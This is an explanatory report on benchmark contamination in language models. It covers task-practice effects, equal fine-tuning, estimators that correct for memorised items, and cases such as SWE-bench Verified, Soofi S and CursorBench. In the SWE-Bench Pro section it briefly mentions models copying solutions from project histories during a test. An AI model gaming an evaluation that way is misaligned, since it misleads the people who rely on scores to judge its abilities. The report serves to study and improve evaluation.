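The lead on MMLU could have come from leaked questions. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran three benchmarks with and without a list of lettered answer options, keeping the questions the same.

The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points. Gaps below 2 points were not significant and may favour either group. The MMLU gap with listed options is slightly smaller than the 7.3 points above because it comes from a separate fit.

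| Benchmark | Options not listed | Options listed | Options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models lead only when the options are listed. If they led because they knew more or had memorised the right answers, they should have led in both formats.

Practice at the format explains both the pattern and why the older models caught up after fine-tuning. Memorised letters could also produce the pattern, because a model that had seen a question with lettered options might recall that the answer was "C" without recognising the answer itself. But they would not explain why the older models caught up, because the fine-tuning data would not have taught them those letters.

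The experiment concerns averages, so individual models may still have memorised items. For example, ConStat estimated 4.6 points of sample-specific inflation on ARC-Challenge for StableLM-2-12B, one of the newer models in the sample. A few such cases would hardly move the average, and similar leaks in older models would offset them. The experiment was also not run on GSM8K, where the newer models' lead was largest. The only evidence on GSM8K is that older models caught up after practising on other problems.

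### Rankings and apparent progress

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that giving 56 models equal fine-tuning changed which ones looked best. On GSM8K, the models moved by 7.7 places in the ranking on average and by as many as 21. On MMLU, they moved by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

Comparisons between model families changed as well. Before equal fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 beat both Llama 2 and Pythia at any given level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Someone choosing between them for their pretraining methods would have mistaken the effect of practice on the task for better pretraining.

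Progress over time also looked much smaller. One curve shows the best accuracy that any older model reached at each level of compute, and a second shows the best accuracy among all models. The area between them measures how far newer models had moved the frontier. It fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

This concerns accuracy per unit of pretraining compute, which is only one kind of progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute, because Meta trained a much smaller model on far more text. The smaller model takes much less compute to run, and giving both models the same fine-tuning doesn't change that.

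Practice also affects claims about emergence, where an ability seems to appear only in large models. Without fine-tuning, the older models began to score above chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 23 times less compute. Evidently, the smaller models could learn the task but had not done so before the practice.

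### New benchmarks and the same lead

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard in June 2024, partly because of contamination. It considered GPQA safe because access to the questions was restricted, and MuSR and MMLU-Pro safe because they were new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis on five of the new benchmarks, including BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and the hardest problems in MATH. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

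| Benchmark | Before equal fine-tuning | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All five initial leads were significant. They look small partly because the benchmarks were hard for these models and the scores were close together. On GPQA, the lead was 14.5% of the gap between the best and worst models' scores, compared with 15.3% on MMLU.

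Restricting access or writing new questions therefore protects against leaked items but not against uneven practice.

The adjustment worked less well on MMLU-Pro and MATH, where the remaining leads were significant. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, whereas most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after fine-tuning and was no longer significant. So the practice data has to match the task fairly closely, and a lead may remain after fine-tuning simply because the data did not match.

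### What the adjustment removes and what it costs

Suppose that a model's score is the sum of three parts: u, which its general ability would earn; p, which it owes to practice on the task; and m, which it owes to memorised items. Enough shared fine-tuning should bring p to the same level for every model. The difference between models 1 and 2 then changes from

(u₁ − u₂) + (p₁ − p₂) + (m₁ − m₂)

to

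(u₁ − u₂) + (m₁ − m₂).

Equal fine-tuning therefore leaves any advantage from memorised items in place, except for what the model forgets in the process, so it can't replace a test on fresh items. It also can't measure how much practice inflated a single score, because it raises the other models' scores instead of lowering that one.

The cancellation depends on saturation, the point at which more practice no longer helps. If the other models have not reached that point, a model that started with a great deal of practice keeps its lead. The fine-tuning must also suit all the models about equally well. Several newer ones, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), so the researchers used a lower one. As a check, they gave the newer models the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' rate the same. The gap on MMLU moved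 only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

Fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while running all the evaluations took about 400. Some comparisons are impossible because an evaluator cannot fine-tune a closed model unless its provider allows it, and many tasks have no suitable training data, or none that an evaluator could afford. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that practice on a developer's private data may be difficult to correct for, since nobody else can give other models the same practice.

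### Tests on later models

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the adjustment on 61 models from six families, including Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They fine-tuned each model separately on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the best result, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models.

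They asked whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

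For GSM8K and MathQA, the pair that ConStat used, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. This supports the earlier evidence that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. It also supports the suspicion that Phi-2's large gap was mostly due to format, although Phi-2 was not among the models tested.

One result makes it less likely that the greater agreement is simply a product of the fine-tuning. Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text from 2025 before fine-tuning tended to rank higher afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The models were all older than the text, so they could not have trained on it. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51.

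The choice of benchmarks probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. An evaluator would find the adjustment hardest to use in these cases.

More fundamentally, the adjustment removes differences that some users care about. A single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues see the original variety as partly artificial because the models had uneven exposure to the tasks. But a model that is already better at medicine than at mathematics is more useful to a doctor who will not fine-tune it.

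The July version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) supported making equal fine-tuning a default part of benchmarking. The 2026 version is more modest and describes it as a complement to ordinary evaluation. Testing after equal fine-tuning measures a model's potential after adaptation, while ordinary testing measures how the model performs as released.

All 61 models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks are also old. It is therefore still unclear how much task practice contributes to the scores of today's strongest models on the long agentic tasks now used to compare them.

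### The dispute over the word

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reserve "contamination" for leaked benchmark data and say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. The researchers doubt that anyone can detect, forbid or discourage task practice in language models, so they would give it to every model.

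Others use "contamination" more broadly. Hugging Face applied it to models trained on benchmark data "or on data very similar to benchmark data". Dekoninck and colleagues count benchmark-specific contamination as a kind of contamination, but the least severe. Spiesberger and colleagues hold that training on semantic duplicates, which they call soft contamination, confounds benchmark scores. By contrast, a 2026 study that added test items to training data treats any gain on the remaining items as generalisation.

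The last two positions can describe the same result, such as Olmo 3's gain of about 21 points on MuSR murder mysteries it had not seen. The learning generalised to new items, but the higher score could still mislead anyone who took it as a measure of general deductive ability.

Although their vocabulary suggests less agreement, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and Spiesberger and colleagues both say that training on similar material distorts comparisons between models. They differ on whether such training is a fault or something evaluators have to accept and allow for.

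Developers now train on common tasks because people want models to do them, which is a good reason not to call this practice contamination. If a company trains a coding agent on thousands of software issues and the agent then fixes its customers' issues, the customers have what they paid for. Training and testing are also hard to separate. Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write* points out that an evaluation has the same three parts as a reinforcement learning environment: a task, a setting for the model to work in and a grader. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers also use benchmark scores to choose their data mixtures and the version of a model they release. If all of this counted as contamination, almost every model would be contaminated, and the word would no longer separate good practice from bad.

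Even legitimate practice narrows the conclusions a score can support. After an agent practices on software issues, a high score is good evidence that it can fix similar issues. The score is weaker evidence that the agent can design a new system, and weaker than the same score would have been without the practice. On MMLU, for example, the newer models' lead was real evidence of skill at multiple choice, but people read it as evidence of knowledge, which was a mistake even if nobody cheated.

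The two sides mostly want to infer different things from a score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show the direction of improvement, and as a certificate of what a system can do. It argues that defenders of benchmarks usually think of them as compasses, while critics think of them as certificates. Task practice can damage either use. Uneven practice changes the models' ranking, though giving them all the same fine-tuning can repair it. If every model has had the same practice, the ranking may be sound, but all the scores can still overstate the wider skill.

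In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls model rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they often carry over from one dataset to another while accuracies do not. Hardt asks whether one would prefer a worse student who came better prepared or a better student who came less prepared. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, sums up Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

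Which model is better depends on how it will be used. Suppose that model P scores 80% as released and model Q scores 70%, but after the same fine-tuning P scores 82% and Q scores 86%. A company that wants to use a model unchanged on this kind of task should choose P, and it has no reason to mind that P's developers prepared it well. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own data should probably choose Q. A company that wants an unmodified model for a different kind of task needs to test both on that task, because these scores don't show which will do better there.

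## What each finding implies for a reported score

People mainly use a benchmark score in four ways: to estimate a model's level ("this model solves 80% of such problems"), to rank models, to measure progress over time, and to predict how well a model will do real work. Contamination damages some of these uses more than others. In the table, *a* is the score on the original items, *b* is the score on fresh items, and *c* is the score on other benchmarks of the same skill, with *b* and *c* adjusted for difficulty.

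| Finding | Absolute level | Ranking of models | Progress over time | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gap | Sound for the skill these benchmarks test | Sound if the other models also have no gap | Sound if the older models also have no gap | Reasonable evidence, though the work may need other skills |
| Sample-specific gap only | Too high; use b | Unsafe until every model has taken the fresh items | Overstated if newer models saw more of the items | Use b, which also holds on other benchmarks |
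| Benchmark-specific gap only | Sound for new questions of this kind, too high for the wider skill | Sound for this kind of question, but may change on others | May reflect practice on the task | Good evidence if the work closely resembles the benchmark, weak otherwise |
| Both gaps | Use b for this kind of question and c for the wider skill | Unsafe for both purposes | Unsafe for both purposes | Use b or c, depending on how closely the work resembles the benchmark |

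A score is easiest to repair when it is used for its level, because a tester can replace the published number. Model B, from the earlier example, scores 80% on the original items and 65% on everything else, so 65% is the right figure for any purpose. Model C scores 80% on original and fresh items and 65% on other benchmarks. Both figures are correct, so a buyer has to know which kind of question the model will face to choose between them.

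Contamination makes a ranking wrong only when the models' gaps differ. If every model scores 10 points too high, the order is still right. But if one model scores 80% with a sample-specific gap of 8 points and a second scores 75% with no gap, the second is better on fresh items, by 75% to 72%. Testing only one model for contamination therefore can't establish where it ranks.

The same reasoning applies to progress, with an older model in place of a rival:

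apparent progress = real progress + (newer model's gap − older model's gap).

If the best score on a benchmark rises from 70% to 80% while the inflation from contamination grows from 2 points to 8, only 4 of the 10 points reflect better models. Published benchmarks are prone to overstating progress in this way, because their items have had more time to spread across the web by the time a newer model trains on it.

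The table also treats each gap as known to be present or absent, but a tester has only a test result, and a test with a few hundred items can easily miss a gap of 5 points. "Neither gap" should therefore mean that the tests found no gap and could have detected one large enough to matter.

### Private items and the gap they leave

Fresh items remove the advantage of memorising the original ones, and keeping the new items private or replacing them regularly stops the problem from returning. Fresh items do not reduce a benchmark-specific gap, as the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues illustrates. Angulo and colleagues count at least five kinds of contamination and conclude that a private test set addresses only one.

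If a model shows a benchmark-specific gap, evaluators need to test the same skill on other benchmarks with different formats and sources, or try the model on the work it will be used for. If they only want to know which model would be best after preparation, giving every model the same fine-tuning can also help, though it doesn't make the absolute scores reliable.

Private benchmarks may also stop separating the best models. In a study of 60 benchmarks published at ICML 2026, Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones but found no statistically meaningful difference. They advise benchmark creators not to rely on private test sets alone.

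This result is weaker than it sounds because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also examined each benchmark at only one point in time, so it did not directly measure how fast any of them saturated.

Nor does saturation measure leakage. The index in the study is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE,

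where s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of their difference. S is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal. That can happen because all five models have mastered the skill, because all have memorised the items, or because all have practised the style. A leak that helped only the leading model would pull the scores apart and make the benchmark look less saturated.

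The index also depends heavily on how one calculates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. Take a benchmark of 500 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90%. With √500, or about 22 items, S is 0.67, which they call moderate saturation. With all 500 items, S is 0.0001, which they call very low. When they used the full item counts across the study, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label.

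Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed format makes the top scores converge even without a leak. If so, keeping test items private would not prevent the convergence, which fits what is known about benchmark-specific contamination. Their study can't test this explanation, however, and it gives no reason to publish test items, since a private set still protects against leaks.

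### Correcting a score for memorised items

When no fresh items are available, a developer can try to correct the original score by dropping the leaked items. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 items leaked, and the model answers 27 of those and 42 of the 70 clean items correctly. Its reported score is 69%, but its score on the clean items alone is 42/70, or 60%.

The 60% score is accurate if the leaked items were about as hard as the rest, because the model would then have got about 18 of them right without the leak. If they were harder and it would have got only 9 right (30%), the true score is (42 + 9)/100 = 51%, and dropping them removes only half of the 18-point inflation. If they were so easy that the model would have got all 27 right anyway, the reported 69% was correct and dropping them makes the score 9 points too low.

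Evidence is mixed on whether easy or hard items leak more. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and circulate them less widely. In Olmo 3's training data, easier CodeForces problems did have more duplicates. But larger ZebraLogic grids, which are usually harder, had more copies than smaller ones.

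A developer also has to know which items the model memorised. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose creating some contamination deliberately in order to measure the rest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, choose some test items at random. Insert some of them into the training data a known number of times and withhold the others.
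2. After training, calculate a membership score, such as Min-K%, for each of these items.
3. Fit a curve with two parameters that turns the membership score into a probability that the model trained on the item. This is called Platt scaling.
4. Use the curve to estimate that probability for every other item in the benchmark.

Let y_i be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if not, and let p_i be the estimated probability that the item leaked. Let q_i be the estimated probability that the model would have got the item right without a leak. To obtain q_i, Wei and colleagues take a second language model's confidence in the right answer and calibrate it on clean items. They compare several estimators of the true score, including these three:

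- Naive: (1/n) Σ y_i. This is the ordinary score.
- Reweighted: Σ (1 − p_i) y_i / Σ (1 − p_i). Each item counts for less the more likely it is to have leaked.
- Combined: (1/n) Σ [p_i q_i + (1 − p_i) y_i]. The more likely an item is to have leaked, the more the estimate relies on q_i instead of the model's actual answer.

With perfect knowledge of the leaks, the reweighted estimator gives 60% in the example. The combined one gives 51% if the leaked items were hard and q_i is accurate. Real predictors are less certain. Suppose p_i averages 0.72 for leaked items and 0.12 for clean ones, and is unrelated to correctness within each group. The reweighted estimate is then

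(0.88 × 42 + 0.28 × 27) / (0.88 × 70 + 0.28 × 30) = 44.52/70 = 63.6%.

If q_i averages 0.6 for clean items and 0.3 for leaked ones, the combined estimate is 56.0%. Both estimates are closer to 51% than the reported 69% is, but neither removes all of the error.

### Results on the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues tested these estimators on Hubble, a set of paired language models. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus items from MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande (a test of everyday reasoning) and PopQA (a set of factual questions). Each inserted item appeared 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The first model's score shows what the contaminated model would have scored without the leak, which a developer with a single model cannot observe.

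The experiment used models with 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues set aside half of the test items to calibrate the predictors. They repeatedly drew 500-item tests from the other half, with leaked items making up 30% of each test.

Detection depended almost entirely on how many times the model had seen an item. For items seen once, four membership scores had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57 (guessing gives 0.5) on the five benchmarks. Even comparing the model with its clean twin gave an AUC of at most 0.60. The AUC was 0.66 to 0.79 for items seen 16 times and at least 0.98 for items seen 64 or 256 times.

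The next table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimator on MMLU, in percentage points. The last three columns cover items seen 64 or 256 times, chosen by how hard they were for the clean twin. "Predicted answers only" averages q_i over all items without using the model's own answers.

| Estimator | Random items, seen once | Random items, seen 16 times | Random items, seen 64 or 256 times | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
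|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Reweighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Predicted answers only | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Items seen once are hard to detect but have little effect on the score, at least in these models. The uncorrected score was off by 1.8 points, and the combined estimator did slightly worse. When random items were repeated more often, the combined estimator removed most of the error.

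Correcting a score is riskier when leaks depend on item difficulty. When only easy items leaked, the uncorrected score was almost exactly right, and correcting it with the combined estimator introduced an error of 11 points. Every estimator was still off by at least 10 points when only hard items leaked. Even with random leaks, the combined estimator was not always best. On PopQA with heavy repetition, its error was 9.1 points, compared with 1.4 for predicted answers alone.

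Reweighting needs accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking of the items. On MMLU, the membership score perfectly separated heavily repeated items from clean ones, but the reweighted estimator still had an error of 6.4 points. Chance differences between the clean items and the full test would account for only about 1.5 points. The leaked items must have kept too much weight, probably because the same curve also had to fit items seen once, which look clean.

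The reweighted estimator needed only about 10 spiked calibration items, spread across the levels of repetition, while predicting correct answers took several hundred. A curve calibrated on Wikipedia passages also worked fairly well on MMLU when repetition was heavy, reducing the error from 13.1 points to 5.5, but with 16 copies it did slightly worse than no correction.

An alternative that doesn't require spiking, adapted from *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, sets the cut-off between clean and leaked items where the estimated inflation is largest relative to the noise. On PIQA and HellaSwag, it did worse than no correction at every level of random leakage. Its published errors on MMLU match those on WinoGrande in all six conditions, so at least one of the two sets of figures must be wrong.

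The simulation is simpler than practice. All its leaks were exact copies, whereas real training data also contains reworded items. For clean items, Wei and colleagues used the clean twin's answers, which removes any random difference between two training runs. They also treat any improvement that spreads from leaked items to others as ordinary generalisation, so a corrected score estimates b, the score on fresh items, and does not correct for the benchmark-specific gap.

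### Counting leaked items as wrong

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a simpler correction, the Anti-Hack score, which marks as wrong every item the model can reproduce. In the 100-item example, this gives 42%, which is too low in all three cases. The Anti-Hack score is equivalent to the combined estimator with p_i = 1 and q_i = 0 for every leaked item.

The choice of correction can decide a ranking. The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks for four models that have had only pretraining.

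| Model | Reported average (%) | Anti-Hack average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from first place to last, but it may not be the weakest of the four models, because it might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, its score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, yet it solved about 97% of the items it did not reproduce. It may have been trained on those items too, so only a test on fresh items would establish its true rank.

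### SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it published evidence that three developers' models had seen some of the tasks. It had GPT-5 question each model about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for details the model could not have inferred. GPT-5 knew the official fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. The table describes the published examples.

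| Model | What the example prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (chat version) | The task's identifier and part of its description | The official fix, including the right class, method and new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's identifier and the subject of the issue | The file, the method, the changed lines and a code comment word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's identifier | Details of the description and the exact change to a text-matching rule |

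GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

These examples are evidence that the model saw particular tasks or the software history behind them. Any resulting advantage is sample-specific if it disappears on issues that arose after the model's training. The `edit_only` case is less clear evidence than the reproduced fixes, because a programmer could learn the same fact from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

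The size of the inflation is unknown because OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce and ran no test on fresh items. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points if a model solves all of them in one run, about as much as the best reported score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Even so, OpenAI's published examples are not enough to establish its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work.

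OpenAI's second reason for retiring the benchmark was faulty tests, which make leaked knowledge more useful. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Tests in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks required details such as a particular function name, and tests in 18.8% checked for features missing from the description. About 82 tasks are faulty, so a model that solved only the other tasks in the benchmark would score about 84%. Near that score, further gains come largely from guessing or remembering hidden requirements.

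The work by Shibaev and colleagues addresses benchmark-specific contamination, which the published evidence does not. The models they studied gained on SWE-bench Verified but often did worse on other programming benchmarks. If a developer switched to a private set of similar tasks, memorised fixes would no longer raise the score, but skill specific to that kind of task still might.

### GPQA Diamond and Soofi S

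In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Its training data included reworded questions from the official training sets of 25 benchmarks. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that outsiders who examined the published data also found reworded test items from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in English and German.

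This happened because the consortium's software chose data by the name "train". GPQA has no training set, but Hugging Face, which hosts it, lists all its questions under that name by default. A later audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

Training on reworded test items is the usual route to sample-specific contamination, but nobody has measured its effect here. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose by 11.1 points, from 32.3% to 43.4%, during the training stage concerned. Its scores also rose by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, so the rise on GPQA Diamond did not stand out and the consortium did not notice the leak. Watching for a sudden jump in a score is evidently a poor way to detect this kind of leak.

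When the consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models, their order did not change. This is a sound remedy for a ranking based on many benchmarks, but it leaves the model without a usable GPQA score. The 9.6-point GPQA lead over Nvidia's similar Nemotron model that the consortium first reported is therefore unusable too. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, confirmed the other results on test data it had withheld from training, though an independent check would be stronger evidence.

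Removing GPQA corrects the accident, but the consortium also intentionally trained Soofi S on reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks. These questions teach the model the format and style of those benchmarks without leaking any test items. Comparisons with models that had less of this practice could therefore still favour Soofi S.

To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks each dataset's contents against the benchmark's original publication instead of trusting the label. This addresses the cause of the problem. The consortium also searches the training data for runs of words that match test items, but that search would miss many reworded items like the ones that got in.

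### CursorBench and Grok 4.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a private benchmark called CursorBench, partly to avoid such leaks. Many of the tasks come from Cursor's internal code, which is not on the public web. Cursor then trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. It disclosed in a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, that an earlier copy of its code had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor called the exact impact unclear and left the CursorBench score out of the announcement.

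The kind of contamination depends on what the copy of Cursor's code in the training data contained. CursorBench pairs a request to a coding agent with the code that Cursor's programmers eventually committed. If the copy included those changes, the model may have memorised solutions, which would be sample-specific contamination. If the copy was older than the changes, the model would have learned only how the code is organised. This would help with any new task in the same code but not with tasks in another company's code, which is a benchmark-specific pattern.

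Two further sets of tasks would separate the effect of memorised solutions from that of familiarity with Cursor's code. One would use changes made to Cursor's code after the copy, and the other would use a different company's private code. A drop in score on Cursor's later changes would point to memorised solutions, while a drop only on the other company's code would point to familiarity with Cursor's. Both comparisons would need reference models to correct for differences in difficulty.

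Cursor said it had removed the code from the data for future models, and it later introduced new long tasks in CursorBench 4.0. New tasks help against memorised solutions, but they would not remove any familiarity Grok 4.5 may already have with the code. The case also shows that private benchmarks are vulnerable because their owner has the items and may be training a model.

### SWE-Bench Pro

A score can also mislead when neither kind of contamination is present. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are longer, and OpenAI found fewer signs of leakage, with no model reproducing a complete official fix. Over eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

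In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written. The estimates differ partly because a task can be broken but still solvable.

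The faults both lower and raise scores. Correct solutions fail when tests are too strict or when descriptions are misleading or omit requirements. Incomplete solutions pass when tests check too little, a fault that the AI-assisted review found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers found in 9.4%.

Neither performance test would reliably reveal these faults. New tasks built by the same automatic method would contain about the same share of broken ones, so scores on the original and new tasks would be close to equal. Another benchmark built from software projects in the same way could have similar faults, so comparing scores on the two benchmarks could also miss the problem. The remedy is to examine the tasks and correct or remove the broken ones.

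However, the audit does not rule out contamination in SWE-Bench Pro scores. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks. The AI-assisted review left only 531 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Only about 30 of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults. The same calculation with the engineers' figures gives at least 36 such passes. Some of these tasks may have been difficult but possible, and the model may have guessed the missing requirements, but it may also have memorized the original fixes.

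Developers have acknowledged that possibility. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and Anthropic reported that its checks had flagged some problems for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. Removing access to those histories prevents this copying, whatever the training data contains.

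### What to publish beside a score

Developers can supply most of what a reader needs to interpret a score, and only they have much of it. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed the disclosures for 30 models, argue that developers should publish overlap statistics or training data whenever they report results on a public test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recommends that they publish adjusted scores as well. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark.

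Overlap statistics address only exposure to the items. To let a reader judge both gaps, a developer should publish:

- the score with its standard error, the number of items and the benchmark's version;
- the prompt, the tools and web access the model had, and how many attempts it made;
- the known faulty items, and the score without them;
- the method and coverage of the search for test items, including reworded ones, with separate scores for items that did and did not match;
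- the score on fresh items, with the scores of reference models on both sets;
- the scores on at least two other benchmarks of the same skill, chosen in advance and from different sources, one with the same answer format and one with a different format;
- any training on the benchmark's official training set or on similar questions, and any use of the benchmark to choose between versions of the model.

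A developer that reports a corrected score should also report the uncorrected one and explain how it treated the leaked items, because the 100-item example can yield a score of 42%, 51%, 60% or 69%. Releasing the spiked items would let outsiders check the calibration.

The same information should accompany scores on private benchmarks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming benchmark without describing its contents or how it had checked them. OpenAI also published its overall findings on the two SWE-bench benchmarks without labels for each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

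A contamination warning should appear wherever the score is reported. Cursor explained the Grok 4.5 leak in a footnote and withheld the score, but the caption on its product page, *Grok 4.5*, lists CursorBench among the results shown.

A standard form for reporting contamination would help, though designing one is difficult. Angulo and colleagues had two people use their form to record what published documents disclosed about contamination. Median agreement between the two was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 when one person repeated the task. Many disagreements were about whether a question applied to the document. No document covered all five types of contamination on the form, and only 13% reported how much effort had gone into getting the best performance from the model. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid entry, which is more useful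 than saying nothing because it shows what nobody has checked.

The main entry for the invented model D could list 80% on the original items, 72% on fresh items and 65% on other benchmarks of the same skill, with a standard error for each. A buyer whose work closely resembles the benchmark would use the 72% score, and one who needs the wider skill would use the 65% score.
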